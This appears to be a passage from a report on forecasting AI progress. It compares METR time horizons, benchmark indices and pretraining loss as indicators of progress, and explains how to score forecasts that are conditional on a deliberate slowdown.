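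### Choosing indicators

Task time horizons have a clear meaning, but METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Several prominent models had no published estimate when METR updated the page in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

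The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that shift would move the date for reaching a given horizon by about five months.

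Benchmark indices, such as the one Ho and colleagues built, cover more abilities and remain usable after individual tests become too easy. Their scale has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain near the top may not equal one lower down. A claim that progress has doubled therefore depends partly on how the scale was built, and also on the mix of tests. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

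Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend curves by how well each predicted data that wasn't used to fit it. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share tasks or when the same new technique raises scores on all of them.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, without using benchmarks. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each successive piece of text. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

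In November 2026, OpenAI released the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten.

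The factor of seven is largely due to how little loss had changed before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the benefit of the delayed research all at once. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and shows a less distinct break, which fits that explanation. Capability indices show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that using them better raises benchmark scores without changing the loss.

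Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objections are to OpenAI's proposal to use it as a basis for limits on AI development:

- Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because reinforcement learning comes later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.
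- Developers could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own.

The first objection applies equally to forecasting. The other two matter mainly if someone imposes a limit.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, estimates how much progress loss fails to capture. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 index points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a forecaster who watched only loss would miss around half of the progress. Ivanov also suggests that developers could make perplexity artificially high, since a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be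 very capable. A sensible projection would therefore include expected values for loss, a capability index and the doubling time of time horizons, and would fix in advance how much each measure counts so that nobody can later pick whichever one looks best.

### When developers slow down on purpose

The August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a slowdown happens, the forecast is void on a strict reading, so the forecaster can't be wrong. To prevent this, the forecaster should define a slowdown beforehand, for instance as the leading developer halting larger training runs for at least three months, and name someone to decide whether one has occurred.

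A scorer can still grade everything up to the start of the slowdown, then correct the forecast date for the change in inputs. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 12 months, and after 6 months developers halve their pace. The remaining 6 months of work now take 12, so the corrected date is month 18. If the milestone is still far off at month 18, the miss counts against the forecast. The correction works best for a measurable change, such as a cut in training compute, and poorly for a secret agreement between companies.

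The condition has two meanings. Imagine 100 possible futures, in 60 of which AI reaches the milestone by 2028 if nobody intervenes. Alarmed governments impose a slowdown in 30 of those 60, and in none of the other 40. Of the 70 futures without a slowdown, 30 reach the milestone, or 43 percent. A forecaster who says 60 percent is right about what would happen if nobody intervened, but will look overconfident to a scorer who counts only the futures where nobody did. The words "as fast as technically feasible" suggest the 60 percent reading, and a forecaster should state that reading explicitly.

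Publishing an unconditional forecast as well removes most of the difficulty. If the chance of a slowdown is 25 percent, and the milestone has a 60 percent chance without one and 20 percent with one, then

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

The forecaster then has a 50 percent forecast, which a scorer can grade whether or not a slowdown occurs. If one occurs, the 25 percent probability assigned to it earns a logarithmic score of −1.39, and the scorer grades the 20 percent forecast instead of the void one.
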